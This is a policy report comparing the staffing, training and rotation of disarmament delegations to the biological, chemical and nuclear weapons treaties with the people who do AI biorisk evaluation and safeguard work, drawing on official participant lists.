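# Who Staffs Disarmament Diplomacy and Who Staffs AI Biorisk Work, and Where Each Group Meets

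## The three weapons treaties, AI biorisk work and the evidence for comparing them

Disarmament diplomats represent their states in talks on limiting or banning weapons, usually as one posting in a longer diplomatic career. Some work from a permanent mission, their country's standing office at an international organisation. Others are capital-based officials, who work in a ministry or agency at home and travel to meetings. Much of their work concerns three treaties: the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) and the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT).

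A newer group of people does AI biorisk work, meaning they study the chance that artificial intelligence helps someone cause serious biological harm. They work at think tanks, at frontier AI companies, which build the most capable general-purpose models, and at AI safety institutes, which are government bodies that test those models. The two groups now share a subject, but they have different employers and mostly attend different meetings.

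### What the treaties forbid and who serves them

The BWC opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975. According to *Universalization Toolkit for the Biological Weapons Convention* (2026), a guide by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) for countries that have not joined, each state party (a country bound by the treaty) undertakes never to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or keep biological agents or toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for protective or other peaceful purposes. The ban also covers equipment for delivering them. It depends on purpose rather than a list of forbidden germs, so a vaccine laboratory may lawfully keep a small stock of an agent that would violate the treaty if it were loaded into a warhead. UNODA counts 189 states parties, four countries that have signed without ratifying and four that have done neither. The Stockholm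 International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) gives 190 states parties in *Biological weapons and health security threats*, but UNODA's figure is safer to use because it houses the treaty's secretariat.

The BWC has no international organisation to implement it and no inspectors. Its permanent staff is the Implementation Support Unit, a small team inside UNODA's Geneva branch which the states parties created in 2006 and fund. In 2022 they agreed to enlarge it from three people to four, according to the unit's background paper *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological...* (2025). Donors pay for a few more people. A vacancy notice, UNODA's *Political Affairs Officer*, describes a post that runs donor-funded BWC projects and reports to a member of the unit. Membership costs little. UNODA estimates that Chad would contribute 64 US dollars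 if it joined, and Israel 11,922.

The CWC, in force since April 1997, forbids states to develop, produce, acquire, stockpile, transfer or use chemical weapons, and obliges them to destroy any they have. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, carries out inspections under the treaty. Its *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use of Chemical Weapons* (2025) reports 3,518 inspections of chemical weapons and 4,891 of industrial plants by the end of August 2025. All 72,304 tons of declared stockpiles had been destroyed by then. Any member may demand a short-notice "challenge" inspection of another, but none has done so. UNEG, the UN system's network of evaluation offices, puts the OPCW's membership at 193 states and its staff at about 500, and a standing board of scientists advises the organisation. Delegations to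 its yearly conference therefore have an institution to run. In November 2025 they set spending for 2026 at 82.9 million euros, authorised staff posts, noted a plan for 210 industry inspections in 2026 and 241 in 2027, and called on 32 members in arrears to pay, according to the published budget decision (OPCW, 2025).

The NPT, in force since 1970, divides its members into two groups. The five states that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) may not give nuclear weapons to anyone or help others to get them. All the other parties promise not to make or acquire any. All parties, including the five, also promise to negotiate in good faith on nuclear disarmament. The International Atomic Energy Agency in Vienna inspects nuclear material in the countries without weapons, but the treaty has no secretariat, so UN staff serve its meetings.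 Their work for the 2026 review conference included a 19-page background paper on a decision the parties took in 1995, *Implementation of the resolution on the Middle East* (United Nations, 2026). At a review conference, delegations go through the treaty's promises, argue over who has kept them and try to agree on a final document.

UN staff have no vote in any of this. In its plan for 2026, the United Nations describes its disarmament office's job as supporting negotiations, offering expertise and helping member states reconcile their positions.

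### What delegations do at a meeting

At meetings of all three treaties, delegates state their governments' positions, negotiate wording and adopt a report. The BWC's recent talks show how slow this can be. In 2022 the states parties set up a working group, open to all of them, to recommend ways of strengthening the treaty. Its seven topics include scientific developments, transparency, and compliance and verification, which means checking that states follow the treaty. The group meets for 15 days a year and adopts its report by consensus, so a single government can delay it.

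In August 2025 delegates had a "rolling text", a draft from the chair with recommendations on all seven topics. They also had to negotiate the report of the session. According to CBW Events, a website that publishes accounts of BWC meetings, delegates proposed amendments to one paragraph, settled the wording informally over the lunch break and adopted the report at 15.14.

The next session, in December 2025, began with a video message from Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, and remarks from the chair. Delegates then started to read through a draft decision, as CBW Events describes in *The opening day of the Seventh Session of the BWC Working Group* (2025). They had not finished the final report by Friday, so they adopted a procedural one, which recorded that the session had taken place and listed the documents states had submitted. CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections,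 and on to the Meeting of States* (2025) calls the report uncontroversial for that reason. The following week, the annual BWC Meeting of States Parties adopted its agenda but could not adopt its programme of work, the timetable for discussing the agenda.

SIPRI does see some progress in the 2025 sessions, with a shift from debating concepts to drafting text. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit organisation in Washington, describes the August 2026 talks in *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026). Delegations broke into smaller groups and made progress on a proposed mechanism for reviewing science and technology, including its reporting schedule, but still disagreed about controls on the transfer of biological materials and equipment. NTI adds that many BWC delegations have few people and little money. Splitting into groups is probably hard for them,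 because one delegate cannot attend two at once.

### What AI biorisk work consists of

AI biorisk work has no treaty behind it and no agreed job description. Much of it is testing whether a model has biological knowledge that could be dangerous if misused, and whether it can pass that knowledge on in a form a person could use. The simplest tests are sets of difficult questions with known answers. In others, biologists spend days questioning the model, looking for advice that goes beyond what a textbook or search engine offers. The most expensive tests are controlled trials in which some volunteers attempt a harmless stand-in task with the model's help and others attempt it without. Specialists call the difference in results "uplift". These trials come closest to measuring whether a model would help someone carry out an attack, though a stand-in task is still some way from a real one.

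Other staff build safeguards. They train models to refuse certain requests, run separate filters on users' questions and the model's answers, and monitor accounts for patterns of misuse. Filtering is hard because much legitimate medicine and biology looks like the material they want to block, so a filter that stops every doubtful question also stops vaccine researchers. Deciding what to block takes someone who knows the biology and someone who knows how the filter behaves.

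Companies also set thresholds, which are written commitments, made before the test results come in, to protect a model more strongly or not release it if it reaches a given level of ability. Someone has to define that level, choose the tests for it, and argue the case to the executives who decide on release. Staff at companies, institutes and think tanks also advise governments by briefing officials, answering consultations and drafting proposals for rules.

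A successful disarmament delegate negotiates a text that governments accept. A biorisk evaluator produces a measurement, which a colleague may use to change how a model behaves, sometimes within days. Neither kind of work can replace the other, because a company's threshold does not bind governments and a consensus report in Geneva does not change how a model answers.

### Why both groups now face the same danger

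On 7 December 2026, as the BWC working group began its tenth session, UN Secretary-General António Guterres sent it a video message about AI. He told the delegates that new technology promises breakthroughs but "the same tools are making the destructive capability of biology more accessible", and that technology is advancing faster than the institutions that should govern it. *AI boosting biological weapons threat* (Hürriyet Daily News) also reports that he urged the group to agree on its report that week and asked states to give the new mechanisms "the people and resources they need to succeed". According to *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (The Brussels Times, 2026), he said the treaty lacks a permanent body to assess science, a dedicated mechanism for cooperation and any means of verifying compliance.

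This was a political appeal made four days before a deadline. Neither newspaper reported Guterres giving a figure for how much AI adds to the danger, or naming a model or a test. A delegate who wanted that evidence would need to get it from the people who run the tests, most of whom work for companies and institutes with no seat at the talks.

The law also connects the two groups. A biological weapon designed with an AI model's help is as illegal as any other, because the BWC's ban depends on purpose and covers toxins "whatever their origin or method of production". But the treaty binds states. UNODA explains that it does not apply automatically inside a country, so each government has to adopt its own measures to prohibit and prevent what the treaty forbids. UN Security Council Resolution 1540 (2004) separately requires all states to have laws that keep such weapons from terrorists and other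 private actors. The biological weapons ban applies to an AI company through national laws of this kind, if legislators have taken AI into account.

AI has also come up in the treaty talks as a possible verification tool. In September 2025 President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to strengthen the BWC, and proposed an AI-driven system for verifying compliance. The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* points out that Washington had opposed verification measures for more than two decades. SIPRI reports that American diplomats then encouraged other countries in the General Assembly's disarmament committee to join the initiative. To judge such a proposal, a delegation needs to know what AI systems can detect, which requires different knowledge from judging what they might teach an attacker. Few foreign ministries have had reason to hire people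 with either kind of expertise.

### What the sources can and cannot show

The best evidence on the diplomats is the participant list. Treaty bodies publish these lists for their formal meetings, giving each delegate's name, country and post, such as ambassador, first secretary or adviser in a ministry of health. UNODA keeps the BWC's lists with the documents of each session. The list that appears to be for February 2026 is dated 5 March, about three weeks after the session was due to end. Such records make it possible to count who attended. The BWC Implementation Support Unit, for example, could report that 20 of the 24 states in the Middle East region took part in the 2022 review conference, including several that had never joined the treaty.

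The delegation lists do not give anyone's degree or previous job. "Counsellor" may mean a lawyer, a career diplomat or a microbiologist on loan. The lists show who was registered, but not whether they spoke or how long they stayed. Officials at home who write the delegation's instructions appear only if they travel to the meeting. These officials are especially hard to trace for the BWC. The CWC requires every member to have a national authority, whereas BWC members are only encouraged to name a contact point. They have put these contact points in different parts of government, and only states parties can open UNODA's online directory of them.

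AI companies publish nothing comparable to a participant list, so evidence about their staff has to be pieced together from other sources. Staff pages and public biographies favour senior people. Research papers name the scientists who did the work, some of them outside contractors, but tend to leave out the policy staff, managers and engineers around them. Job advertisements describe the people an employer wanted, who are not always the people it hired. Companies also keep some information secret, with good reason, because some test results could help an attacker. These sources probably make the AI side look more scientific than it is, because most of the scientists' colleagues are not named on papers. Outsiders also rarely know how many people work on a company's biorisk team, so they usually can't calculate the share from each profession, as they can calculate the share of a treaty delegation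 that came from a health ministry.

The comparisons below separate a person's post, meaning the job they hold, from their training, meaning what they studied or practised beforehand. Where the record gives only a post, the training is treated as unknown. For example, Ambassador Frederico S. Duque Estrada Meyer of Brazil chairs the BWC working group, and his official biography is on the session's web page, UNODA's *Working Group on the Strengthening of the Convention Tenth Session*. It lists more than forty years of postings, from the embassy in Iraq in 1980 to the ambassadorship in Israel that ended in 2024, but does not mention what he studied, so concluding that he has no scientific training would be a guess. Similarly, a "research scientist" at an AI company may have a doctorate in virology, computer science or another field.

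## How disarmament diplomats are recruited, trained and rotated

### From a foreign ministry to a disarmament post

No treaty sets qualifications for delegates. Each government recruits its own diplomats and decides how long they stay in a post, so a virologist and a former trade negotiator have an equal right to speak for their country. Most disarmament diplomats join a foreign ministry first and start working on weapons issues later, when a posting requires it.

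The conditions for the UN disarmament fellowship, a training programme for officials, give some idea of whom governments send. Under UNODA's *Guidelines 2026 United Nations Fellowship Programme* (2025), candidates need a nomination from their government, good English, and either a master's degree or a first degree with relevant experience. UNODA does not ask for a degree in any particular subject, so candidates do not need a science degree. They should already work on international security or be about to start, and the recommended age is between 25 and 40.

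A diplomat can change subject many times after joining a ministry. One American officer wrote anonymously about more than a decade of service across seven countries in the September–October 2025 issue of The Foreign Service Journal, the magazine of the US diplomats' professional association. The officer had worked in public diplomacy, helped to lead a language scholarship programme and handled investment visas before moving to climate diplomacy. A move to disarmament would have been a similar change.

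Officers may know their next post months ahead. Another American, with 15 years' service, described in the November–December 2025 issue of The Foreign Service Journal how a panel approved a new overseas posting in December 2024 and the travel orders arrived the following June. Such a gap leaves time to read up on a new subject, and the UN's introductory course in Geneva admits people whose ministries will post them there within six to twelve months.

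Posting lengths vary with the country and the job. The same issue of the magazine mentions a technology specialist who accepted a two-year assignment in Washington after 12 years abroad. Under its fellowship guidelines, UNODA considers whether candidates are likely to stay in the field for at least two years after the fellowship, which suggests that people do not normally stay for ten.

Ambassadors also rotate between posts. By August 2025, Ambassador Meyer of Brazil, the BWC working group's chair, had moved from Israel to become permanent representative to the Conference on Disarmament, the standing negotiating forum in Geneva, according to the working group's *List of participants* (2025).

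Men hold more of these posts than women. In *Still Behind the Curve*, Dalaqua, Egeland and Hugo (2019) found that women made up 33 per cent of representatives in the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee in 2017, but 49 per cent in its committee on social and humanitarian questions. Some diplomats told them that colleagues regard weapons as a "hard" subject and associate it with men. Both committees draw largely on the same foreign ministries, so the gap probably comes from how ministries assign diplomats to subjects as well as from whom they recruit.

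### Several subjects on one desk

In a small mission, disarmament may be only part of a new arrival's job. Cameroon sent its ambassador, a first counsellor and an assistant to the August 2025 session of the BWC working group. The counsellor and the assistant both cover human rights as well as disarmament. The combination makes some sense in Geneva, where the UN Human Rights Council also meets, but the two subjects share little technical knowledge. In the Comoros, the foreign ministry official responsible for legal disputes and human rights also handled the BWC and travelled to the session.

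Other missions have to spread their people even more widely. Brunei and Mongolia each use one mission for the UN, the World Trade Organization and other bodies in Geneva, and each sent an ambassador and one junior colleague. Estonia sent only a third secretary, and the Bahamas only a second secretary. Their titles do not include a subject, so they do not show how many subjects each diplomat handles. But a diplomat who attends every day of the working group spends three working weeks a year there, which leaves less time for other subjects.

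Even a small delegation may include someone who works only on disarmament. Singapore's only delegate was a counsellor for disarmament, and Niger's was an adviser on disarmament questions. Richer countries often keep a separate delegation to the Conference on Disarmament, whose members can concentrate on weapons. Japan's delegation to the Conference supplied five of the country's seven delegates in August 2025.

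Even a diplomat who works only on disarmament may have to follow landmines, outer space, cyber security, autonomous weapons and the BWC. *Helping Geneva's Newly Arrived Disarmament Diplomats Get Their Bearings* (2024), from the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), reports that some newcomers have never worked on arms control before, while others combine it with many unrelated topics. All of them have to learn each forum's rules while its meetings are under way. UNIDIR, an autonomous institute within the UN, helps run the course meant to deal with this problem.

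### What newcomers learn

The Disarmament Orientation Course, which UNIDIR and UNODA hold in Geneva every September, is short. UNIDIR's *Programme 2025 Disarmament Orientation Course* (2025) sets out six modules of two hours each, twelve hours in all, spread over two weeks. Classes ran from eight to ten in the morning, which left most of the working day free. The modules covered:

- the UN's disarmament bodies and current trends
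- the Conference on Disarmament, including its nuclear agenda
- outer space
- the BWC
- conventional weapons
- AI, autonomous weapons and cyber security

The two-hour BWC module had to cover the treaty's history, the working group and the effects of new science. In the AI module, which was about military uses, participants learned the state of the talks on autonomous weapons and then simulated a negotiation. The syllabus does not mention AI systems that could help someone make a pathogen, although a speaker could have raised them in the BWC module. The CWC, whose organisation is in The Hague, had no module.

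UNIDIR's *Building diplomatic capacity in disarmament and global security* reports that 47 diplomats and officials attended the institute's disarmament orientation course in September 2025. The course has taken 244 diplomats from more than 100 states since 2019, according to UNIDIR's *Disarmament Orientation Course*. Richer and poorer countries both use it. In 2025, 30 per cent of participants came from Asia and the Pacific, 28 per cent from the UN's "Western Europe and others" group, and 19 per cent from Africa.

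UNIDIR calls the twelve-hour course a basic introduction. That is enough time to learn what the forums are and whom to ask, but not to become an expert on biological weapons. The course also aims to build trust between newcomers, which may matter as much as the content because they will soon be negotiating with one another.

The UN disarmament fellowship trains fewer people in much more depth. It has trained over 1,170 officials from 173 states since 1979, according to UNODA's *Disarmament Fellowship*. For 2026 UNODA offered up to 25 places on a programme running from February to October, and each government could nominate one person. Fellows took at least eight online courses, then made study visits to Geneva, Vienna, New York and any countries that invited them, and researched a topic part-time under a mentor. They were not allowed to work for their governments during the visits, but their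 governments still had to pay their salaries. The UN paid for flights and gave a daily allowance. For a mission with two or three diplomats, losing one for weeks at a time could be a greater burden than paying the salary.

The visits let officials see what the treaties regulate. In 2023, fellows toured the OPCW's chemistry centre, nuclear laboratories in Austria, the former Soviet test site at Semipalatinsk and the memorials in Hiroshima and Nagasaki (United Nations, 2024). They also attended a briefing in Switzerland on a laboratory built for the most dangerous pathogens, and practised drafting a mandate for talks on autonomous weapons. In 2024 they spent one full day in Geneva on the BWC, about four times as long as the orientation course spends on it. That year's Geneva visit was shorter than before because the UN was short of money.

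The 2015 programme also had 25 fellows but ran for just under ten weeks, from 24 August to 30 October (United Nations, 2016). The newer version covers more of the year, partly because it includes online and part-time study.

Some fellows go on to the work they trained for. Cameroon's assistant for disarmament and human rights was a fellow in 2024 and a BWC delegate in August 2025. The totals alone give little indication of how typical this is, because fellows receive a certificate for attending, and the count of people trained since 1979 includes those who moved to another subject the following year.

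Senior diplomats also need training. In Vienna, where much nuclear diplomacy takes place, the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation runs a three-day course on nuclear issues for ambassadors, according to Open Nuclear Network's *ONN Advisory Council Chair participates in VCDNP Ambassadors Course*.

### Offices that keep the subject when people leave

Some governments have a permanent arms control office, so staff and files remain when a diplomat leaves. Britain's is the Counter Proliferation and Arms Control Centre, which has staff in both the foreign and defence ministries. It supplied six of Britain's 14 delegates to the August 2025 BWC session. Two more were analysts from the foreign ministry's Arms Control and Disarmament Research Unit. A British diplomat new to Geneva could ask one of them what happened the last time a proposal came up.

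China's foreign ministry has a Department of Arms Control, which sent a deputy director and a third secretary. Japan's foreign ministry has a division for the biological and chemical conventions alone. Other countries put the office outside the foreign ministry. South Africa's Non-Proliferation Secretariat is in its trade department, and Czechia's non-proliferation department is part of its nuclear safety authority.

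Staff may rotate even when their office is permanent. The Chinese third secretary holds a diplomatic rank and may well move to an embassy next. Continuity is more likely where a ministry also employs civil servants who can stay with one subject. The United States had many such civil servants. One of them, who also wrote for The Foreign Service Journal, retired in March 2025 after 30 years on nuclear nonproliferation, having learned from predecessors and trained successors. Layoffs four months later spared the official's own office but, by the official's account, eliminated key offices it worked with.

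### The 2025 reorganisation in Washington

The State Department has reorganized its arms control specialists several times. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, founded in 1961 as an independent agency, merged into the department in 1999. The Arms Control Association's *State Reorganization to Merge Arms Control, Nonproliferation Offices* describes the merger as the start of a long decline in staff numbers. The merger also created an under secretary meant to be a senior independent adviser to the president on nuclear issues, but the Carnegie Endowment (2025) judges that the office never became as strong as intended.

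In 2005 and 2006 the State Department cut its arms control and nonproliferation bureaus from three to two. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO, 2009), which audits federal agencies for Congress, explained that the old structure had not dealt adequately with newer threats such as terrorists acquiring weapons of mass destruction. The reform fell short of some of its goals, according to Federal News Network's *GAO says State Department merger is lacking* (2009).

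The 2025 changes were larger. The Foreign Service Journal's *State Department Unveils Reorganization Plan* (2025) reported that on 29 May the department sent Congress a plan to close, merge or streamline about 300 bureaus and offices. The two bureaus for arms control and nonproliferation became one. On 11 July the department laid off about 1,350 people. The Dispatch, an American news outlet, counted 1,100 civil servants and nearly 250 foreign service officers among them. These figures cover the whole department, but most of the people dismissed were civil servants, who can stay with a subject for decades.

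Rotation affected who lost their jobs. The cuts did not directly target staff serving abroad, and the officer who had moved into climate diplomacy blamed their dismissal on being in a domestic assignment at the time.

A former official wrote in The Steady State's *July 11 2025 A Sad Day For American* (2025) that the department had eliminated its entire office for multilateral disarmament diplomacy. A senior adviser on chemical and biological weapons, who had a doctorate in physical science and more than eight years at the department, told The Foreign Service Journal that the adviser's own office still formally existed because a law required it, but had lost nearly all its working-level federal posts. Equivalent offices in the same bureau lost nobody, according to the adviser.

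These witnesses knew the work well, but they had lost their posts or seen colleagues lose theirs, and some of their claims go too far. The retired nonproliferation official wrote that nobody remained who could handle the disarmament issues that come up in Geneva. But some expertise on biological weapons had survived. A month after the layoffs, the United States sent 11 delegates to the BWC working group, including four from the State Department's Office of Chemical and Biological Convention Affairs, one of them a physical scientist. Three of the 11 had "acting" titles, including the head of the US delegation to the Conference on Disarmament and her deputy, though the participant list does not give a reason.

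Congress did not know the scale of the loss either. In a September 2025 letter published by Rep. John Garamendi's office, a group of Democratic lawmakers asked Secretary of State Marco Rubio which nuclear and chemical weapons experts had left, how long each had served, and who would now represent the country at NPT and CWC meetings. The answers would show the total years of experience lost, which individual testimony cannot provide.

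Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary responsible, defended the merger before a Senate committee in March 2026. He said in *Arms Control and Transforming International Security Functions at the State Department* (2026) that the old bureaus "were often at odds with each other" and that their work was now integrated. He listed as early successes a civil nuclear cooperation agreement that had entered into force, completed negotiations on five more, and a doubling of visa refusals to protect sensitive technology. Most of these are bilateral or domestic, so they are poor evidence of how well the department can negotiate with more than a hundred other states at once.

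DiNanno also described a new Bureau of Emerging Threats, which deals with malicious uses of AI. The merged arms control bureau handles the BWC and the proposed AI system for verifying compliance with it. An American delegate with a question about AI and biological weapons may therefore need answers from two bureaus, though both now report to the same under secretary.

### What generalists and specialists each bring

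The case for generalists is that treaty talks are mostly about what governments will accept. A diplomat who has worked on trade and regional conflicts may see why a delegation is blocking a paragraph when the reason is unrelated to the text. Generalists can also judge what their own government would give up in one negotiation to gain something in another, and may know from years in embassies and ministries which politician has to approve the exchange. The State Department made a related argument in its 2025 notice to Congress, according to an unofficial copy. It wanted regional bureaus to take over many specialised policies so that decisions would fit "overall diplomatic strategy". It made an exception for security assistance, most of which it planned to consolidate with the under secretary for arms control.

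The NPT's recent history partly supports this. Bonnie Jenkins, President Joe Biden's under secretary for arms control, recalls in The Steady State's *Consensus Lost* that Russia blocked the 2022 review conference in its last three hours over wording about Ukraine. The 2026 conference also failed, with wars in Ukraine and Iran under way. A better understanding of warheads would not have settled either dispute.

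Jenkins nevertheless argues for specialists. She says negotiators need to know weapons systems, inspection methods and what earlier conferences agreed, and that they reach consensus outside the formal meetings through personal relationships that take decades to build. Many of the experts she led have left the department. After the 2026 conference, the United States still had no dedicated ambassador for the NPT or the Conference on Disarmament. Jenkins counts this neglect among three causes of the conference's failure, along with the breakdown in relations between the major powers and unresolved regional conflicts.

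It is hard to say how much staffing matters. The 2022 conference failed too, three years before the layoffs, when Jenkins was in office, so the loss of experts cannot be the main reason these conferences break down. Losing them could still reduce one country's influence over a text or leave its delegates unaware that they are reopening an old bargain, but a conference's failure would not reveal either effect.

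Dan Hanfling, a professor of emergency medicine, and Adam Tewell, a doctoral student in public administration, want technical experts to have a more central role in diplomacy on biological weapons. In the German Marshall Fund's *Operational Biosecurity Diplomacy*, they point out that knowledge of AI and biotechnology is scattered across companies, universities and governments. They would bring it into existing diplomatic processes through regular contact between experts and officials, so that specialists work alongside generalist diplomats without replacing them. The proposal is plausible, but Hanfling and Tewell offer no example of a negotiation that such an arrangement improved.

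Specialists and generalists also depend on each other. The retired civil servant with 30 years in nonproliferation regarded coordination between offices, usually considered a generalist's strength, as an essential skill. Rotating diplomats can change subject every few years because specialists remember the last round and write the briefing. When a ministry dismisses those specialists, its generalists lose their source of advice. A newcomer with twelve hours of training then has to rely on allies, UN staff and outside experts, as diplomats from small missions may already have to do.

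## Who sits in the delegations, counted from official lists

Governments choose their own delegates, so finding out who attends requires counting them. By this report's count, the BWC Working Group's list of participants for August 2025 includes 479 delegates from 122 states parties. That total excludes observers, UN staff, non-governmental groups and countries that have only signed the treaty. About a third of the treaty's 189 parties registered nobody, including New Zealand, Nigeria and Viet Nam.

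Most delegations were small, with a median of three people. Eighteen countries sent one person and another 27 sent two, which makes 72 people from 45 countries. The eight largest delegations had 89 people between them: the United Kingdom (14), Russia (12), the United States, Kenya and Saudi Arabia (11 each), and China, France and Uganda (10 each).

### Scientists in small and large delegations

BWC delegations contain few scientists overall, as people who follow the convention often remark. Roughly 65 of the 479 delegates, about one in seven, worked for a health, science or agricultural body, a university or a laboratory, or had a scientific job title. These delegates were concentrated in the bigger delegations. About 70 of the 122 delegations came entirely from foreign ministries and permanent missions.

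| Delegates sent | Number of delegations | Delegations with at least one person from a scientific or health body, or with a scientific title |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 67 | 4 |
| 4 or 5 | 29 | 10 |
| 6 or more | 26 | 20 |

Some cases are borderline. The count includes a government analyst from the health ministry of Mauritius and leaves out a nature conservation expert from Poland's climate ministry. Different choices would change the totals by a few but not the pattern.

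Larger delegations are more likely to include a scientist because they have more people, but size explains only part of the difference. If the 65 scientists had been distributed at random among all delegates, about 17 of the 67 smallest delegations would have included one. Only four did. A likely reason is cost. A diplomat at the Geneva mission is already in the city, whereas a microbiologist from the capital needs a flight, a hotel and two weeks away from the laboratory. A government with only one or two seats will usually give them to people already in Geneva.

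Five of the 18 one-person delegations, however, had no diplomat. Morocco and Togo each sent the director of their national hygiene institute. Eswatini's delegate came from its ministry of natural resources and energy, Tajikistan's from an agency for chemical, biological and nuclear safety, and Uzbekistan's from an inspectorate that covers mining and industrial safety. Libya sent five members of its National Biosafety and Bioethics Committee and nobody from its mission.

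Several of these delegates were also their country's contact point for the treaty. Other countries' contact points had varied jobs. Kenya's was the acting head of the national science commission, Uganda's was an officer in the defence ministry, and Tunisia's was a foreign ministry official. A very small delegation can still bring technical knowledge when the contact point works in a laboratory or a health institute.

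Some larger delegations also had no one from a scientific or health body. France sent ten delegates, and Japan, Indonesia and Chile sent seven each. Four of Chile's delegates worked for the defence ministry. All six of Sudan's came from its Geneva mission.

### Eight delegations by employer

The table below groups the members of eight delegations by their listed employer. It counts Geneva mission staff as foreign ministry staff unless the list shows they work for another department.

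| Country | Foreign ministry or mission | Defence ministry or armed forces | Defence laboratory | Civilian health, science or agriculture | Police or interior ministry | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 8 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 14 |
| Russia | 5 | 1 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 12 |
| United States | 8 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 11 |
| Kenya | 3 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 2 | 11 |
| China | 6 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 10 |
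| Brazil | 3 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 8 |
| India | 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| Australia | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

Foreign ministries supplied 41 of these 76 people, a little over half. The rest came from very different institutions. Britain took its technical advice from the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, which sent two biological advisers and a member of its international biosecurity programme. Russia's experts came mostly from civilian agencies: two from the public health and consumer protection service, two from the veterinary and plant health service, and one each from the medical-biological agency and the agriculture ministry. The United States sent a health attaché and a science adviser from one of the energy department's national laboratories.

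Kenya's delegation was the most varied. It included three diplomats, two people from the national science commission, the managing director of the plant health inspectorate, a director of veterinary research, a university lecturer in a biochemistry and microbiology department, a research director, the police's head of forensic services and a biosecurity expert from the interior ministry. Judging by their job titles, they could have discussed crop disease, laboratory rules and criminal evidence without consulting experts at home. Four of Iran's seven delegates came from biotechnology, vaccine and veterinary bodies.

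Technical staff may also attend because of what the treaty might require of their own institutions. If the working group recommends new declarations about laboratories, the people who run the laboratories will have to complete them. The list doesn't show whether a veterinary official came to help the diplomats understand animal disease or to protect the veterinary service from extra work.

### Why an employer is a poor guide to knowledge

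The table groups delegates by employer, so scientists who work for a foreign ministry would count as "foreign ministry". One example is the State Department's physical scientist. Three other State Department delegates are listed as "Dr", but their doctorates may not be in science. South Africa's foreign ministry sent two technical advisers whose titles describe them as biological and chemical researchers.

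Delegates from health or research bodies may not be laboratory scientists. An officer of a health commission, for example, may be an administrator with no laboratory experience. One of Germany's delegates worked at the Robert Koch Institute, the national public health institute, but headed a coordination unit for an international partnership. Another came from a peace research institute, where "senior researcher" usually means a social scientist or a lawyer.

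Some entries give almost no information. Nine of Saudi Arabia's 11 delegates appear only as "Delegate". One of those nine names appears in a chemical weapons list three months later as the interior ministry's manager of explosives. The other eight may be just as specialised, so the Saudi delegation counts here as unknown rather than as having no scientists.

The number of names also doesn't measure how much work a delegation can do. Thirteen of the 479 people listed have the title of intern, or its French or Spanish equivalent, and they come from 11 countries. Three of Costa Rica's five delegates were interns, and Denmark's delegation consisted of a first secretary and an intern. An intern can help by taking notes in a second room when the talks split into groups, but cannot agree to wording on a government's behalf.

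### Australia in 1999 and 2025

A change over time would be more informative than a single count, and Australia seems to show one. Its delegation list from the 1999 BWC talks included two research scientists. In August 2025 it sent five people, all from the foreign ministry or its Geneva offices. These two lists alone don't establish that Australian diplomacy has lost its scientists.

The two lists can't support that conclusion, because the meetings had different purposes. In 1999 states were negotiating a legally binding protocol to verify compliance with the BWC. Delegates had to settle which facilities a country would declare and what inspectors could do there, so it was useful to have a scientist in the room every day. The 2025 working group had a broader agenda, some of it organisational or legal, and had not agreed that there would be any inspections. A government could reasonably send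 scientists to the first meeting and consult them by email during the second.

Chance can also change the count in a delegation of five, because one illness or cancelled flight can remove the only scientist. A fair test would compare the same type of meeting over many years and for many countries. Australia's delegation to the chemical weapons conference in November 2025 also included no one from a scientific body. This is slightly better evidence that Australia now relies on diplomats at such meetings, but it is still only one more list.

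### The same countries at the chemical weapons conference

The OPCW's *List of Participants of the Thirtieth Session of the Conference* (2025) covers the CWC's yearly conference, held over five days in The Hague in November 2025. By the same counting method, it lists about 720 delegates from 158 states parties, with a median delegation of four. Those states make up 82 per cent of the CWC's members, whereas about 65 per cent of the BWC's members sent delegates in August.

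| Country | Foreign ministry or mission | Defence, including laboratories | Industry, trade, energy, science or national authority | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 8 | 10 | 2 | 20 |
| Russia | 12 | 2 | 5 | 19 |
| Brazil | 3 | 8 | 2 | 13 |
| China | 7 | 2 | 3 | 12 |
| United States | 8 | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| India | 5 | 0 | 2 | 7 |
| Australia | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Kenya | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

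Foreign ministries again had just over half the seats, 51 of 89, but this time none of the eight countries sent anyone from a health ministry or an agricultural body. Instead they sent officials who deal with chemical companies, such as three from China's ministry of industry, an engineer from the US Commerce Department, and the head of Britain's CWC national authority, which is part of the energy department. Kirill Lysogorskiy, a deputy minister of industry and trade, led the Russian delegation.

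The treaty's inspections probably account for much of this. OPCW inspectors visit chemical plants, so a country's national authority has to collect declarations from companies and let the inspectors in. About 20 delegations included someone from a national authority or an equivalent committee. These officials deal with the OPCW all year, and the conference directly affects their workload because it sets the number of industrial inspections. South Korea even brought two people from its chemical industry association. One of its delegates in Geneva had come from a biotechnology industry body, which was unusual there.

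Defence laboratories were also more visible in The Hague. Britain sent six people from its defence laboratory, twice as many as to the BWC session, including the chief of chemical and biological analysis and a team leader in the study of natural toxins. Brazil's eight defence delegates included the head of a military laboratory for chemical analysis. Finland, which sent only foreign ministry staff to the BWC session, brought two specialists from its institute for verifying the CWC. The CWC's inspection system gives a recognised role to laboratories that can identify a nerve agent in a soil sample, and the BWC has no such system.

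Algeria's delegations show the same sorting within one country. Its eight delegates in Geneva included people from the Pasteur Institute, a biotechnology research centre, the police and the civil protection service. In The Hague, three of its six delegates came from the interministerial committee that implements the CWC.

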